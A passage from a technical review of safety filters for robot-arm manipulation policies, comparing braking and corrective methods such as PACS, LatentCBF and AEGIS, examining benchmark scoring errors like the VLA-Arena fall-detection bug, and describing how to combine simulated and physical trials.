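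When the optimization has no solution, this filter executes the policy's original action and logs the event. Testers should check any filter for this behavior, because the optimization is most likely to have no solution when the arm is already in a dangerous state. The results should include the number of such steps and what the arm did during them.

The simulated test used a π0.5 policy and six patterns of hazard motion, with 624 rollouts per pattern. The filter lowered the share of rollouts with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3% and raised the rate of safe success from 29.4% to 50.4%. A physical SO-101 arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 rollouts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. These are large improvements, but the remaining collisions in simulation show that the theorem guarantees little once its assumptions fail.

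Average task success barely changed, from 62.9% without the filter to 61.4% with it, but it fell by 1 to 7 percentage points in the four patterns where the hazard moved away in a line or back and forth. The corrections did not severely reduce the policy's performance, which matters for the dispute described below.

### Braking along the planned path

Römer and colleagues argue that a filter for a generative policy should change the arm's speed but not its path. Their method, PACS, short for path-consistent safety filtering (and unrelated to PACT in the previous section), works as follows:

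1. The policy generates an action chunk, and the software turns it into a series of joint positions for the arm to pass through.
2. A planner computes the fastest smooth motion through those positions within the arm's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk.
3. Up to a thousand times per second, the filter takes the next short piece of that motion and adds a braking maneuver that stops the arm on the same path.
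4. It computes all the space the arm could occupy during this combined motion, and all the space that people and moving objects could occupy in the same period.
5. If the two regions do not overlap, the arm executes the short piece. If they do, the arm executes the last braking maneuver that passed the check.

Computing these regions is called reachability analysis. It resembles the separation distance calculation in the second section, repeated continuously with the arm's actual shape and posture. The regions are deliberately overestimated so that they contain every motion the assumptions allow.

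The proof of safety starts with the arm at rest, which counts as safe. The filter lets the arm begin a new piece of motion only if it has verified a way to stop afterwards. If the next check fails, the arm can still use that stop, so it can always reach a safe state.

For some tasks, contact is acceptable or even necessary. The filter then permits an overlap as long as the arm's kinetic energy is below a limit. Römer and colleagues used these limits on a real Franka arm:

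- Sorting blocks beside a person: 0 joules, so the arm must be at a standstill wherever contact is possible
- Taking a block from a person's hand: 0.265 joules if the hand can move freely, and 0.014 joules if the arm could clamp it
- Feeding a person with a fork: 0.001 joules, based on the eye

With an illustrative effective mass of 4 kg, the three nonzero limits allow speeds of about 36, 8 and 2 centimeters per second. Whether a hand is free or clamped therefore greatly affects how fast the robot can work.

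PACS relies on the policy's input staying much the same when the arm slows down. The real policies received camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so an arm paused halfway to a block gave them much the same input as an arm moving through that position. For a policy that also receives the arm's speed, a pause might be an unfamiliar input. Testers should check another policy's inputs before applying PACS results to it.

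### The assumptions behind the proof

PACS takes its proof from an earlier system called SARA shield. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, state what that proof assumes:

- The system can measure where the person's body parts are, with known bounds on error and delay.
- No body part approaches the arm faster than 1.6 meters per second.
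- The arm follows its planned motion within a known error, and the maximum speed, acceleration and jerk of each joint are known.
- The person does not actively move into a harmful contact.
- The software has a model of every surface against which the arm could clamp someone.

The speed limit needs particular attention because 1.6 meters per second is a walking speed, and a quick reach can exceed it. The assumption that sensors detect the person needs the same attention. If the arm hides a hand from the camera, the filter will compute the wrong region and the proof will not apply. Testers can easily check what happens by blocking the camera's view of the hand during a trial.

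Under the assumption about active movement, the filter counts as "safe" in the proof even if a person is hurt by swinging an arm into a stationary gripper.

Thumm and colleagues tested the energy limits on a Schunk arm. They pressed four contact shapes, from blunt to sharp, against a force-measuring device set up to imitate five body parts, and repeated each combination five times. No force exceeded its limit. They also had the arm strike pendulums of different masses, and the energy passed to the pendulum stayed below the limit each time. These experiments tested the contact calculation well but did not test perception, because the researchers told the system where the imitation body part was. A team using a different arm or tool would need to repeat the experiments.

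They also measured how much braking slows the robot's work. In simulation, they replayed 30 recordings of people working at a table and calculated how far an arm would get compared with one that ignored the person. An arm that stopped before any possible contact covered 59% of the motion, while SARA shield, which allows contact at low energy, covered about 93%. A safety test should report a figure like this alongside success, since a robot that spends nearly half its time waiting may be safe but impractical.

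### What "success preserved" means for PACS

Römer and colleagues tested PACS in simulation on three standard tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg. They added a ball that moved across the table and ran 100 rollouts of each task per method. In the results table, "PACS switched off" means the software converted each chunk into a planned motion in the same way but never braked.

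| Method | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, no filter | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| PACS switched off | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| CBF filter | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| PACS, one action at a time, no contact | 97% | 26% | 0% | 41% |
| PACS, one action at a time, low-energy contact | 94% | 33% | 4% | 44% |
| PACS, whole chunk, no contact | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
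| PACS, whole chunk, low-energy contact | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

Römer and colleagues conclude that the PACS filter preserves task success. This is true when the baseline is PACS switched off, which scored 70%, compared with 69% and 72% with the filter working. Compared with the original controller, though, average success fell by about 20 percentage points, and success on the square nut fell from 74% to 30% without contact and 38% with low-energy contact. This loss came with the software that PACS needs in order to brake, not from the braking itself.

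They attribute the loss mainly to small errors in converting gripper positions into joint angles. Timing may also have contributed, because the original controller executed eight 50-millisecond actions between the policy's observations, while the other setup executed two 100-millisecond actions. Whatever the cause, someone who installs PACS on a working robot will compare the robot's performance with what it was before. A test of any filter therefore needs three conditions: the original controller, the complete filter software with interventions disabled, and the working filter. Comparing the first two shows the loss from installing the software, and comparing the last two shows the loss from the interventions.

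The same caution applies to the CBF filter's 4%. The filter also used the conversion to joint angles, so the best score it could be expected to reach was closer to 70% than to 91%. Planning a smooth motion from the whole chunk also made a large difference. PACS scored only 41% and 44% when it handled actions one at a time. If the CBF filter also received single actions, part of the gap between it and PACS comes from planning rather than from braking.

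The hardware tests had 30 rollouts per condition. Every success with PACS was a safe success.

| Task and policy | Success, PACS off | Success, PACS on | Unsafe time steps, PACS off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% |

With PACS on, no time step in any of the 120 rollouts violated the constraint. The success rates in each pair differed by at most one rollout in 30. This makes a severe loss of performance unlikely, but a loss of 10 percentage points could easily go undetected with only 30 rollouts per condition.

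Any finite number of trials without a violation leaves a small violation rate possible. The constraint also applies to the regions that the software computes, not to observed contact, so a count of zero violations mainly confirms that the filter enforced its own condition in real time. An independent record, such as a force sensor in the gripper or a second tracking system, would show whether the computed regions contained the real person and the real arm.

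The quantitative feeding trials used a printed face with a cut-out mouth, which cannot flinch, turn away or bite down on the fork. These are the movements that make feeding dangerous. Römer and colleagues also fed a real person, and the arm slowed down as it should, but they present this as a demonstration and give no success rate. The feeding figures therefore support claims about the control software and the fork's path, but not about how the system performs with a person who moves unexpectedly.

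On the sorting task, the team also ran a CBF filter on the real arm. The filter succeeded in 43% of rollouts, compared with 80% for PACS. With 30 rollouts each, a difference of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. The recorded gripper paths support the proposed explanation, since they show that the CBF filter often pushed the arm out of the region the demonstrations covered. The team reported no violation rate for the CBF filter, so the comparison does not show whether the two methods were equally safe.

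Another test suggests that the conversion software does less harm on the real arm than in simulation. With nobody in the workspace and the blocks always in the same place, the standard controller and PACS both succeeded in 93% of rollouts. PACS took 21.7 seconds per rollout, and the standard controller took 25.2. But sorting blocks may require less precision than the square nut did, so this does not rule out a loss on finer work.

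### A barrier learned from images of spilled candy

All the filters so far need a distance or an energy that software can calculate, but no simple formula describes whether an open bag of candy is about to spill. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) train a network to supply the barrier instead. Their method, LatentCBF, needs recorded robot motions and images that people have labeled as spill or no spill.

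It starts with a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. A second network uses the labels to learn a margin ℓ, which is positive for latent states without a spill and negative for those with one. The margin describes only the present, so it can be positive when a robot is holding the bag by its closed end and hasn't spilled anything yet, even though lifting the bag will cause a spill.

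The filter therefore uses a value V that looks ahead:

V(z) = min( ℓ(z), the highest V that any action can reach next )

Here z is the latent state, and V is the worst margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If the margin is currently 0.8 but every possible continuation leads to −0.3, then V is −0.3. Because V covers the future, a filter with a perfectly computed V would avoid the dead ends that trap a filter with a one-step condition.

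Reinforcement learning inside the world model produces Q(z, a), an estimate of V after action a. At each step, the filter samples several thousand candidate actions. It keeps those for which Q(z, a) is at least α times the value for the safest action, apart from a small extra margin, and executes the one closest to the policy's action. If the safest action has a value of 0.4 and α is 0.85, a candidate needs a value of at least 0.34. If no candidate qualifies, the robot follows a separate safety policy. Checking 7,600 candidates took about 10 milliseconds.

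Two changes to the training made this work. Ordinary training on yes-or-no labels produces a margin that jumps at the boundary, which gives the filter no early warning. Nakamura and colleagues penalize steep changes so that the margin falls gradually as a spill gets closer. They also include the task policy's actions when training Q. In a separate test with a fixed, unsafe lifting motion, a version trained only on the safety policy's actions still spilled candy in 20% of trials.

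In the main test, a Franka arm had to lift an open bag of candy. The base diffusion policy had learned from 215 demonstrations, some grasping the bag safely at the open end and others unsafely at the closed end. The researchers chose three starting positions based on how the unfiltered policy behaved from them, and ran 20 trials per method from each. One comparison method, a switching filter, hands control to the safety policy whenever the task policy's action looks unsafe. A trial counted as a stall if nothing spilled but the robot did not lift the bag.

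| Unfiltered policy's behavior | No filter | Switching filter | LatentCBF without the smooth margin | LatentCBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | 100% spilled | 10% lifted, 90% stalled | 100% stalled | 100% lifted |
| Always safe | 100% lifted | 100% lifted | 100% lifted | 100% lifted |
| Sometimes unsafe | 15% lifted, 85% spilled | 5% lifted, 95% stalled | 15% lifted, 85% stalled | 40% lifted, 60% stalled |

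LatentCBF spilled nothing in 60 trials, but neither did the other two filters, so the spill rate does not distinguish them. They differed only in how often they stalled. From the first starting position, there were 20 stalls without the smooth margin and 20 successful lifts with it, which is strong evidence that the margin matters.

Nakamura and colleagues report average success rates of 80% for LatentCBF and 38% for the switching filter. These averages weight the three starting positions equally. A robot that usually started in the third position would succeed about half as often as the average, so the results for each position are more useful.

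The test setup also favored a corrective filter because the researchers deliberately taught the policy a safe grasp as well as an unsafe one. When the filter blocked the unsafe grasp, the policy had a learned alternative. Most policies will not have seen demonstrations of a safe alternative for every hazard.

LatentCBF has no formal guarantee. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains one reason. If the world model discards the detail that distinguishes a safe situation from an unsafe one, both can have the same latent state, and the filter then treats them alike. Prediction errors are another weakness. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes comparing each predicted latent state with the one computed from the next real image, and making the filter more cautious when they differ. Testers could record the same difference to detect when a filter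 is operating in situations its training data didn't cover.

Learned filters are not always as reliable as the one in the candy bag test. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested filters that work from images and a written constraint on 50 scenes per task. In one task, the robot collided in 56% of scenes when using a filter trained only for that constraint and in 46% when using one trained for all constraints. With versions that received the exact positions of obstacles, the robot finished more tasks and had similar or fewer collisions. A tester can use such a version to find out whether poor perception or a poor barrier is causing the failures.

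### Whether to correct the path or only the speed

Römer and colleagues object to corrective filters in general because changing the path tends to take the policy out of distribution. Their own comparisons support this. So does the result from the third starting position in the candy test, which Nakamura and colleagues attribute to LatentCBF sometimes driving the policy out of distribution. They cite the PACS study when they discuss this limitation.

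Other results show that the objection does not always hold. LatentCBF raised success from 0% to 100% in the first starting position by changing what the arm did. The filter that Agarwal and Raghunathan tested changed average task success by less than two percentage points. A correction is harmful when it puts the robot somewhere the policy cannot continue from. Whether this happens depends on the obstacle, the training data and the filter.

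Braking can leave a robot stuck behind a stationary obstacle, which corrective filters can sometimes avoid. If a cup stands permanently on the planned path, an arm with PACS stops in front of it and stays there. The policy will generate new chunks, but if it has learned only one route, it will probably keep choosing the blocked one. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving obstacles and leave stationary ones to future work on replanning. Their hardware tests involved people whose hands came and went, where waiting works best.

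Huang and colleagues tested the opposite situation, placing an obstacle directly on the path to the goal in every rollout. A Franka arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer. The team includes Römer and Angela Schoellig, who both helped develop PACS, but this time they used a CBF filter that could push the gripper off its path. They tried to solve the problem through the training data. Each policy learned from 200 demonstrations, of which 50 were ordinary. The other 150 either were also ordinary, followed varied paths with no obstacle, or went around an obstacle by different routes.

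The table shows task success over 20 rollouts. No filtered rollout involved a collision, but every unfiltered one did, so safe success in the first row was zero.

| Training data and filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T N1.5, sponge | GR00T N1.5, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no filter | 30% | 45% | 35% | 70% |
| Ordinary, CBF filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, CBF filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
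| Avoidance, CBF filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

With ordinary training data, the results mostly support the objection. The filter prevented every collision but reduced task success in three of the four cases, and π0.5 almost never finished. When trained on varied data, the policies finished most rollouts with the same filter. The filter therefore reduced success partly because its corrections led the policies to places they lacked experience with.

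The demonstrations along varied paths are more interesting to a tester because nobody has to predict the obstacle. They also helped with obstacles of a different size, type or location. With every other kind of test obstacle, both sets of varied data outperformed ordinary data by at least 20 percentage points. When the team cut the additional demonstrations from 150 to 50, π0.5's safe success rate on the sponge task was still 60% and 50% with the two kinds of varied data, compared with 5% with ordinary data.

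Policies trained on better data still needed the filter. When Huang and colleagues switched it off, the share of collision-free rollouts on the sponge task fell from 100% to 80% for the policy trained on varied paths and to 65% for the one trained on avoidance. With unfamiliar obstacles, it fell to 50% and 35%, respectively. The safety result should therefore be credited to the filter and the success result to the data.

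These experiments do not include PACS. Huang and colleagues reason that braking cannot get past a blocked path. This follows from how braking works, but nobody has measured how often a policy would eventually generate another route while the arm waits. Römer and colleagues also did not test their CBF filter with a policy trained on varied paths. With such a policy, the 43% they measured on sorting might have been considerably higher.

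A fair comparison would change only the filter and keep the same policy, source of obstacle positions and method of turning action chunks into motion. It would include scenes where a hand crosses the path and leaves, a cup stays on the path, and a cup stands close to the path without blocking it. Both filters should have the same time limit, long enough for a braking arm to wait for the hand, so that safe waiting doesn't count as failure. The comparison should count stalls separately in each scene. It should also test two versions of the policy, one trained on ordinary demonstrations and one on varied demonstrations, because that difference changed results by up to 85 percentage points in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

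Braking works only if standing still is safe. That is a reasonable assumption for an arm near a person's hand, unless the hand is already trapped, but an arm that stops while holding a tilted, open bag of candy will keep spilling it. A tester should stop the arm at several points in the task, including the worst ones, and check whether the constraint still holds ten seconds later.

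## Running the simulated tests and checking the scorer

In a simulator, a tester can stop the arm at the worst moment of a task thousands of times without causing a real spill. The simulator also tracks the position of every object, so a program can score each rollout without a human observer. But people must design the scenes and write the scoring program, and a mistake in either can change which policy looks safer.

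### How SafeLIBERO builds a test

*VLSA* introduced a safety filter, AEGIS, and a simulated benchmark for testing it, SafeLIBERO. The benchmark adds an everyday obstacle, such as a moka pot, a milk carton or a wine bottle, to 16 tabletop tasks from LIBERO. At Level I, the obstacle stands close to the object the arm has to pick up. At Level II, it stands farther away but in the arm's path. Using both levels for each task gives 32 scenarios with 50 rollouts each, or 1,600 rollouts in total.

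Within a scenario, the positions of the obstacle and the other objects vary over a small range. The designers sampled these positions in advance, and *SafeLIBERO Benchmark*, the code's documentation, describes a file of 50 starting states per scenario. Every policy therefore faces the same layouts, which makes comparisons fairer. But running the benchmark again adds no new layouts, and a team that tunes its method on these starting states may overfit to them.

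The documentation also supplies a few lines of code for detecting collisions. At every step, the code compares the obstacle's position with its starting position and records a collision if

|Δx| + |Δy| + |Δz| > 1 mm

This check detects a push from any part of the arm or from an object in the gripper. It doesn't rely on simulated forces, which are unreliable. But it misses a touch that doesn't move the obstacle, and it doesn't measure rotation, so a bottle that spins on the spot counts as untouched. It also tracks only one obstacle per scene, so the arm can knock over anything else without a penalty.

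The rollout continues after a collision, so the arm can push the wine bottle aside, put the bowl on the plate and still score a task success. This also shows whether the arm recovers after a collision. The rollout ends when the task is finished or the time runs out, after 300 steps (15 seconds) in three of the four suites and 550 steps in Long, the suite of longer tasks. If a benchmark stopped at the first collision, its success rate would already be a safe success rate. A tester therefore needs to know which rule each benchmark uses before comparing their success rates.

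### From a camera image to a barrier

AEGIS corrects the policy's actions with a control barrier function, like several filters in the previous section. To find the obstacle, it goes through these steps:

1. GLM-4.5V, a vision-language model, receives the instruction and a camera image and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as "red milk carton".
2. GroundingDINO, a program that finds objects from text descriptions, draws boxes around the candidates, and the software keeps the box with the highest confidence.
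3. Depth measurements from two viewpoints turn the contents of the box into a cloud of points in space.
4. The software deletes points outside the workspace, then the 20% of points farthest from the center of the cloud, then everything except the largest cluster.
5. It fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the remaining points. A second ellipsoid surrounds the gripper, and the filter keeps the two apart.

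The theorem in *VLSA* guarantees that the gripper never hits the obstacle if the system has picked the right object, the point cloud is complete and correctly filtered, and the ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the gripper. Like the barrier proofs in the previous section, it also assumes a safe start and continuous control. Commands sent every 50 milliseconds only approximate continuous control. The theorem does not cover the rest of the arm, a second obstacle or an object in the gripper.

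Step 4 can break the theorem's assumptions. Deleting the outermost 20% of points removes stray measurements, but it can also remove the handle of a moka pot, leaving part of the obstacle outside the ellipsoid.

The AEGIS team tested the filter with π0.5 as the base policy. In one set of tests, the policy could move the gripper but not turn it. In the other, it could do both.

| Policy | Collision avoidance, moving only | Task success, moving only | Collision avoidance, moving and turning | Task success, moving and turning |
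|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 15.1% | 22.8% | 11.3% | 26.2% |
| π0.5 | 18.7% | 50.9% | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% | 68.9% | 67.5% |

(The paper gives 5.7% instead of 11.3% for OpenVLA-OFT. Its results for the four suites are 8.3%, 19.5%, 11.5% and 6.0%, which average 11.3%. The other 17 averages in the paper's table agree with their rows.)

The best-known results, 77.9% and 68.1%, come from tests in which the policy could not turn the gripper. This restriction lowered the base policy's success rate, especially on the Long suite, where π0.5 succeeded in 35.8% of rollouts without turning and 54.3% with it. When the policy could turn the gripper, AEGIS raised average success by about 10 percentage points instead of 17, and on the Long suite it lowered success from 54.3% to 46.3%. Most robots need to turn the gripper, so the results with turning are the better guide.

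Even in the easier setting, 22.1% of rollouts had a collision despite the theorem. The AEGIS team attribute this mainly to perception. Sometimes the system picked the wrong object or located it wrongly, and sometimes the filtering made the obstacle look smaller than it was. They add that parts of the arm the filter does not protect occasionally hit something. They also saw the arm avoid the obstacle but then fail the task, for example because the gripper had risen to a height rare in the training data.

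This explanation is plausible, but *VLSA* doesn't say how many collisions had each cause. A program could count them in simulation by checking, for each collision, whether the system had named the right object, whether the ellipsoid enclosed it, and which part of the robot touched it first.

### Two averages and the rate between them

The collision avoidance rate and the task success rate don't determine the safe success rate. If 77.9% of rollouts had no collision and 68.1% finished the task, the share that did both is at least

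77.9% + 68.1% − 100% = 46.0%

and at most 68.1%. It would be 46.0% if the arm finished the task in every rollout with a collision, and 68.1% if no successful rollout had a collision. A robot that finishes safely less than half the time is very different from one that does so two-thirds of the time, and the two published averages fit both.

The averages still show that AEGIS helped. Without it, π0.5 avoided collisions in only 18.7% of rollouts, so its safe success rate was at most that. AEGIS therefore raised safe success by at least 27 percentage points.

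*SafeDojo* measured the joint rate directly for AEGIS, but with a different base policy, a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on collision-free demonstrations in SafeLIBERO scenes.

| Scenarios | Task success, without → with AEGIS | Safe success, without → with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Level I | 52.1% → 32.4% | 39.0% → 28.5% |
| Level II | 52.1% → 33.1% | 43.4% → 30.5% |

Adding the filter to this policy lowered safe success. The share of successes that were safe rose, from 75% to 88% at Level I, but the arm finished far fewer tasks. The SafeDojo team ran AEGIS as a baseline for their own method and may not have found its best settings. Still, the result shows that a filter that helps one policy can hurt another. The filter probably had less room to improve safety here because the policy had already learned from demonstrations that avoided the obstacles.

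### Taking obstacle positions from the simulator

In *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026) used SafeLIBERO to test a method that corrects a chunk of actions while π0.5 is still generating it. After each of the ten flow-matching steps, the software adds up the planned movements to predict where the gripper will be after each of the next ten actions. If the predicted path breaks a barrier condition, the software makes the smallest change to the ten movements that satisfies the condition. The next flow-matching step starts from the corrected chunk, so the network can adapt the rest of the motion. The software treats the obstacle as a sphere and reads its position from the simulator.

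The method avoided collisions in 82.8% of rollouts and finished the task in 81.6%. English and colleagues list both rates for each of the 32 scenarios, for their method and for AEGIS. These figures set tighter limits on the safe success rate, the share of rollouts that finished the task without a collision, than the overall rates do. In one scenario, AEGIS finished 92% of rollouts but avoided collisions in only 32%, so at most 32% were safe successes. Averaged across scenarios, the limits are 46.2% and 62.4% for AEGIS and 64.4% and 76.8% for their method. The ranges don't overlap, so their method had a higher safe success rate than AEGIS in these tests.

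However, the comparison is unfair. AEGIS had to find the obstacle in camera images, while the newer method received its exact position. The numbers for AEGIS also match those in *VLSA*, which suggests that English and colleagues copied them instead of running AEGIS themselves. The time limits must have differed too, because in 7 of the 32 scenarios the newer method's average rollout was longer than AEGIS's maximum. In one scenario, the newer method averaged 484 steps, while AEGIS had to stop at 300. Extra time gives a slow policy more chances to finish, so part of the gain in task success may come from the longer time limit.

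Collisions still occurred in 17.2% of rollouts, and misidentified obstacles cannot be the reason because the obstacle's position came from the simulator. English and colleagues point out that their barrier protects only the gripper, and that its simple shapes can underestimate the clearance some objects need. In one scenario, their method avoided collisions in only 46% of rollouts. Better perception alone would therefore probably not have brought AEGIS close to 100% collision avoidance, although the two methods differ too much to show how many of AEGIS's collisions came from perception errors.

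These tests don't show what happens if the camera misplaces the obstacle, the arm blocks the view, or the system picks the wrong object. The method keeps a safety margin of only 1 cm, so a 2 cm position error could easily eliminate it. A tester can measure the effect of such errors without a real camera by adding errors of 1, 2 and 5 cm to the simulator's positions. It would also help to run AEGIS with exact positions and the newer method with AEGIS's perception, all with the same time limit.

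### A scorer that charged robots for succeeding

VLA-Arena is another simulated benchmark with a public leaderboard. It ranks policies by success and by a safety cost, which increases when the robot does things like touch an obstacle or knock something over. Readers take a lower cost to mean a safer policy. In July 2026, its maintainers merged a change to the scoring code that they labeled a "non-breaking" bug fix. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (Jiang, 2026) compared the old and new code in November and found that the old version often counted objects as fallen when nothing had touched them.

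The old code decided whether an object had fallen by comparing its final pose with a stored one, and the stored pose was often wrong. In the scenes with moving obstacles, the simulator placed each object at a random angle and stored that angle. The test then moved the objects to a fixed layout without updating the stored angles. For teapots, the typical error was between 38° and 102°. A second bug mixed up the order of the numbers that describe a rotation, which lowered the threshold for a fall from about 29° to 11°. In the scenes with stationary obstacles, the stored heights were about 7 cm too high, and the code counted a drop of 5 cm as a fall.

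Jiang exposed the fault with a null policy, which never moves the robot. The old code reported a fall in 1,352 of 1,560 checks on teapots and in all 1,950 checks on the stationary objects. The new code reported no falls in 5,720 checks.

The fault affected rankings because the old code checked for falls only when the robot had finished its task. It therefore penalized a policy for falls that never happened each time the policy succeeded, but not when it failed. Jiang ran both versions of the code on the same 500 rollouts of π0 and 600 rollouts of SmolVLA.

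| | π0 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 89.4% | 36.0% |
| Mean cost, old scorer | 6.36 | 3.92 |
| Mean cost, new scorer | 1.08 | 15.30 |
| Cost per successful rollout, old → new | 7.08 → 0.39 | 10.23 → 0.36 |
| Cost per failed rollout, old → new | 0.34 → 6.96 | 0.37 → 23.71 |

SmolVLA looks safer with the old scorer, but π0 looks much safer with the new one, even though the robots' movements did not change. When Jiang removed the falls from the old scores, the two policies scored almost the same.

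The revised code counts an object as fallen if it tilts by more than 30°, and it also checks for falls when a rollout runs out of time. It records much more contact between the gripper and obstacles, and most of SmolVLA's higher cost under the new code comes from this contact in failed rollouts. Much of the contact was real, since an obstacle had moved more than 2 cm or tilted by at least 30° in 79% of the SmolVLA rollouts where only the new code added cost for contact.

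Jiang does not treat the new scores as a valid safety ranking either. The new cost rises with failure, much as the old one rose with success, partly because failed rollouts last longer and have more time to accumulate contact. The new fall check looks for tilt, so it can also miss an object that drops off the table and lands upright.

The fault probably still affects many published numbers. In one group of tasks, the old code makes the cost exactly ten times the success rate, and 26 of the 30 leaderboard entries fit that pattern. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, though it doesn't prove which version produced each entry. At the time of the audit, the installable package still contained the old code.

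### Checking a scorer by hand

Testing a null policy takes the least compute of the checks and needs no graphics card. The policy holds the arm still in every scene for the maximum length of a rollout, so any violation the scorer reports is false. In SafeLIBERO, this would show whether any obstacle shifts by more than 1 mm just by settling onto the table.

A null policy cannot reveal violations that the scorer misses, so the tester also has to cause some on purpose. For a cup on a table, a script could make the arm:

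- touch the cup without moving it
- push it by 5 mm
- turn it on the spot
- hit it with the elbow
- hit it with a carried object
- knock over something else nearby

The tester writes down beforehand what the scorer should report in each case. SafeLIBERO's check will probably miss the first, third and last cases. That may be acceptable, but readers need to know about these misses to interpret a collision rate.

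People should also watch some ordinary rollouts, both with and without reported violations, and judge them before seeing the score. Jiang planned to compare the VLA-Arena scorer with human judgments but used two copies of one AI model instead. The copies tended to make the same mistakes, so their agreement was weak evidence, and the main test was inconclusive.

When the scoring code changes, the tester should apply both versions to the same recorded rollouts. This requires saving the starting state and every action, not just the final score, because the robot may move differently if the policy is run again. Jiang accepted a replay only if it matched the original exactly, which happened only on the same type of processor. The report should name the version of the scoring code and give the safety cost separately for successful and failed rollouts.

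Simple arithmetic can reveal some errors. With 50 rollouts per scenario, every rate has to be a multiple of 2%, yet English and colleagues list a collision avoidance rate of 77% for AEGIS in one scenario. *VLSA* reports a rate of 79.6% for the Long suite, but the closest rates possible with 400 rollouts are 79.5% and 79.75%. The cause may be a typo or a few missing rollouts, and correcting it would change the overall average by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Adding up four numbers was enough to find a bigger error, the wrong average for OpenVLA-OFT.

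### Adding a few physical trials to many simulated ones

Even a correct scorer only measures what happens in the simulator. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), another simulated safety benchmark, names contact physics, hardware delays and unpredictable people among the things it cannot fully reproduce. Physical trials include all of these, but they are slow. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine the two in a method called SureSim:

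1. Define the range of settings that the claim is about, such as the objects and their positions, and draw a large number of settings from it at random.
2. Build a simulated copy of each setting and run the policy there.
3. Pick a small number of the settings at random and run the policy in the physical versions too.
4. Use the pairs of physical and simulated results to correct the simulated average.
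5. Calculate a confidence interval for the corrected average.

The corrected estimate is

mean of all simulated scores + mean of (physical score − simulated score) over the pairs

Suppose a policy finishes safely in 78% of 1,000 simulated settings. Sixty of those settings also have a physical trial. In these 60, the policy finishes safely 80% of the time in simulation but only 70% on the real arm. The simulator overstates the rate of safe finishes by 10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 68%.

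The interval is valid for any number of trials as long as the score has known limits, such as 0 and 1, and the settings are drawn at random. If the simulator is inaccurate, the interval is wide but still contains the true average at the stated rate.

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a Franka arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They evaluated two policies, a diffusion policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate and a version of π0 trained on seven objects. Each test used 60 pairs and between 700 and 2,100 additional simulated objects. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with partial credit for grasping the object. The team made the simulated scores steadier by averaging 20 simulated attempts, from slightly different positions, for each physical starting position.

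| Test | Correlation between physical and simulated scores | Variance of physical scores | Variance of the difference | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

The share of physical trials "saved" is the number of extra trials needed to get an equally narrow interval without simulation, divided by the total needed without simulation. For the diffusion policy, the 90% confidence interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.160. This is a modest gain for the work of building hundreds of simulated scenes, but it may be worthwhile if the scenes already exist.

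Simulation helps only if the difference between the paired scores varies less than the physical scores do. This is the case when

correlation > (standard deviation of simulated scores) / (2 × standard deviation of physical scores)

If the two kinds of score vary equally, the correlation has to be above 0.5. In the last row of the table, π0 had an average physical score of 0.98. Almost every trial went well, so there was little variation for the simulator to predict, and its errors only added noise.

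The same problem is likely to arise in safety tests. Suppose an arm hits the cup in 2% of physical trials, and the simulator also shows collisions in 2% of settings, but different ones. The variance of the physical results is about 0.02, and the variance of the difference is about 0.04, so the simulated rollouts would widen the interval. To narrow it, the simulator has to predict which settings lead to a collision, which is harder than matching the overall rate. Badithela and colleagues tested task scores, not safety. SureSim is therefore more promising for measuring safe success, which often lies well between 0% and 100%, than for confirming that collisions are rare.

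Testers can also easily break the requirement for random draws. Badithela and colleagues had no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models, so they took the additional simulated objects from an existing library. In the test with four starting positions, π0's simulated score averaged 0.820 on copies of the real objects but 0.772 on the library objects. These averages give a corrected estimate of about 0.78, compared with 0.825 from the physical trials alone. If the claim concerns objects like the 120 real ones, most of that gap is error that the interval doesn't account for. A tester can avoid this by drawing all the settings from one list before deciding which to run physically.

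If testers calculate the interval both with and without the simulated data and report the narrower one, it will be wrong more often than its stated confidence level allows. Badithela and colleagues offer a version that corrects for this by dividing the permitted error between the two calculations, with three-quarters for the combined data and one-quarter for the physical trials alone.

SureSim can correct for a bad scorer in the simulator. If that scorer reported false falls, as VLA-Arena's did, the paired trials would reveal the difference between the simulated and physical results, and the corrected estimate would have a wider interval. SureSim can't correct for mistakes in scoring the physical trials, because it treats those results as the truth.

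## Running trials on physical robot arms

Physical trials are easier to bias than simulated ones, because people arrange the scene, decide when to stop the arm and often judge the outcome. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recommend a procedure that reduces these biases. They focus mainly on task success, so safety trials need some additions.

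### Writing the criteria first

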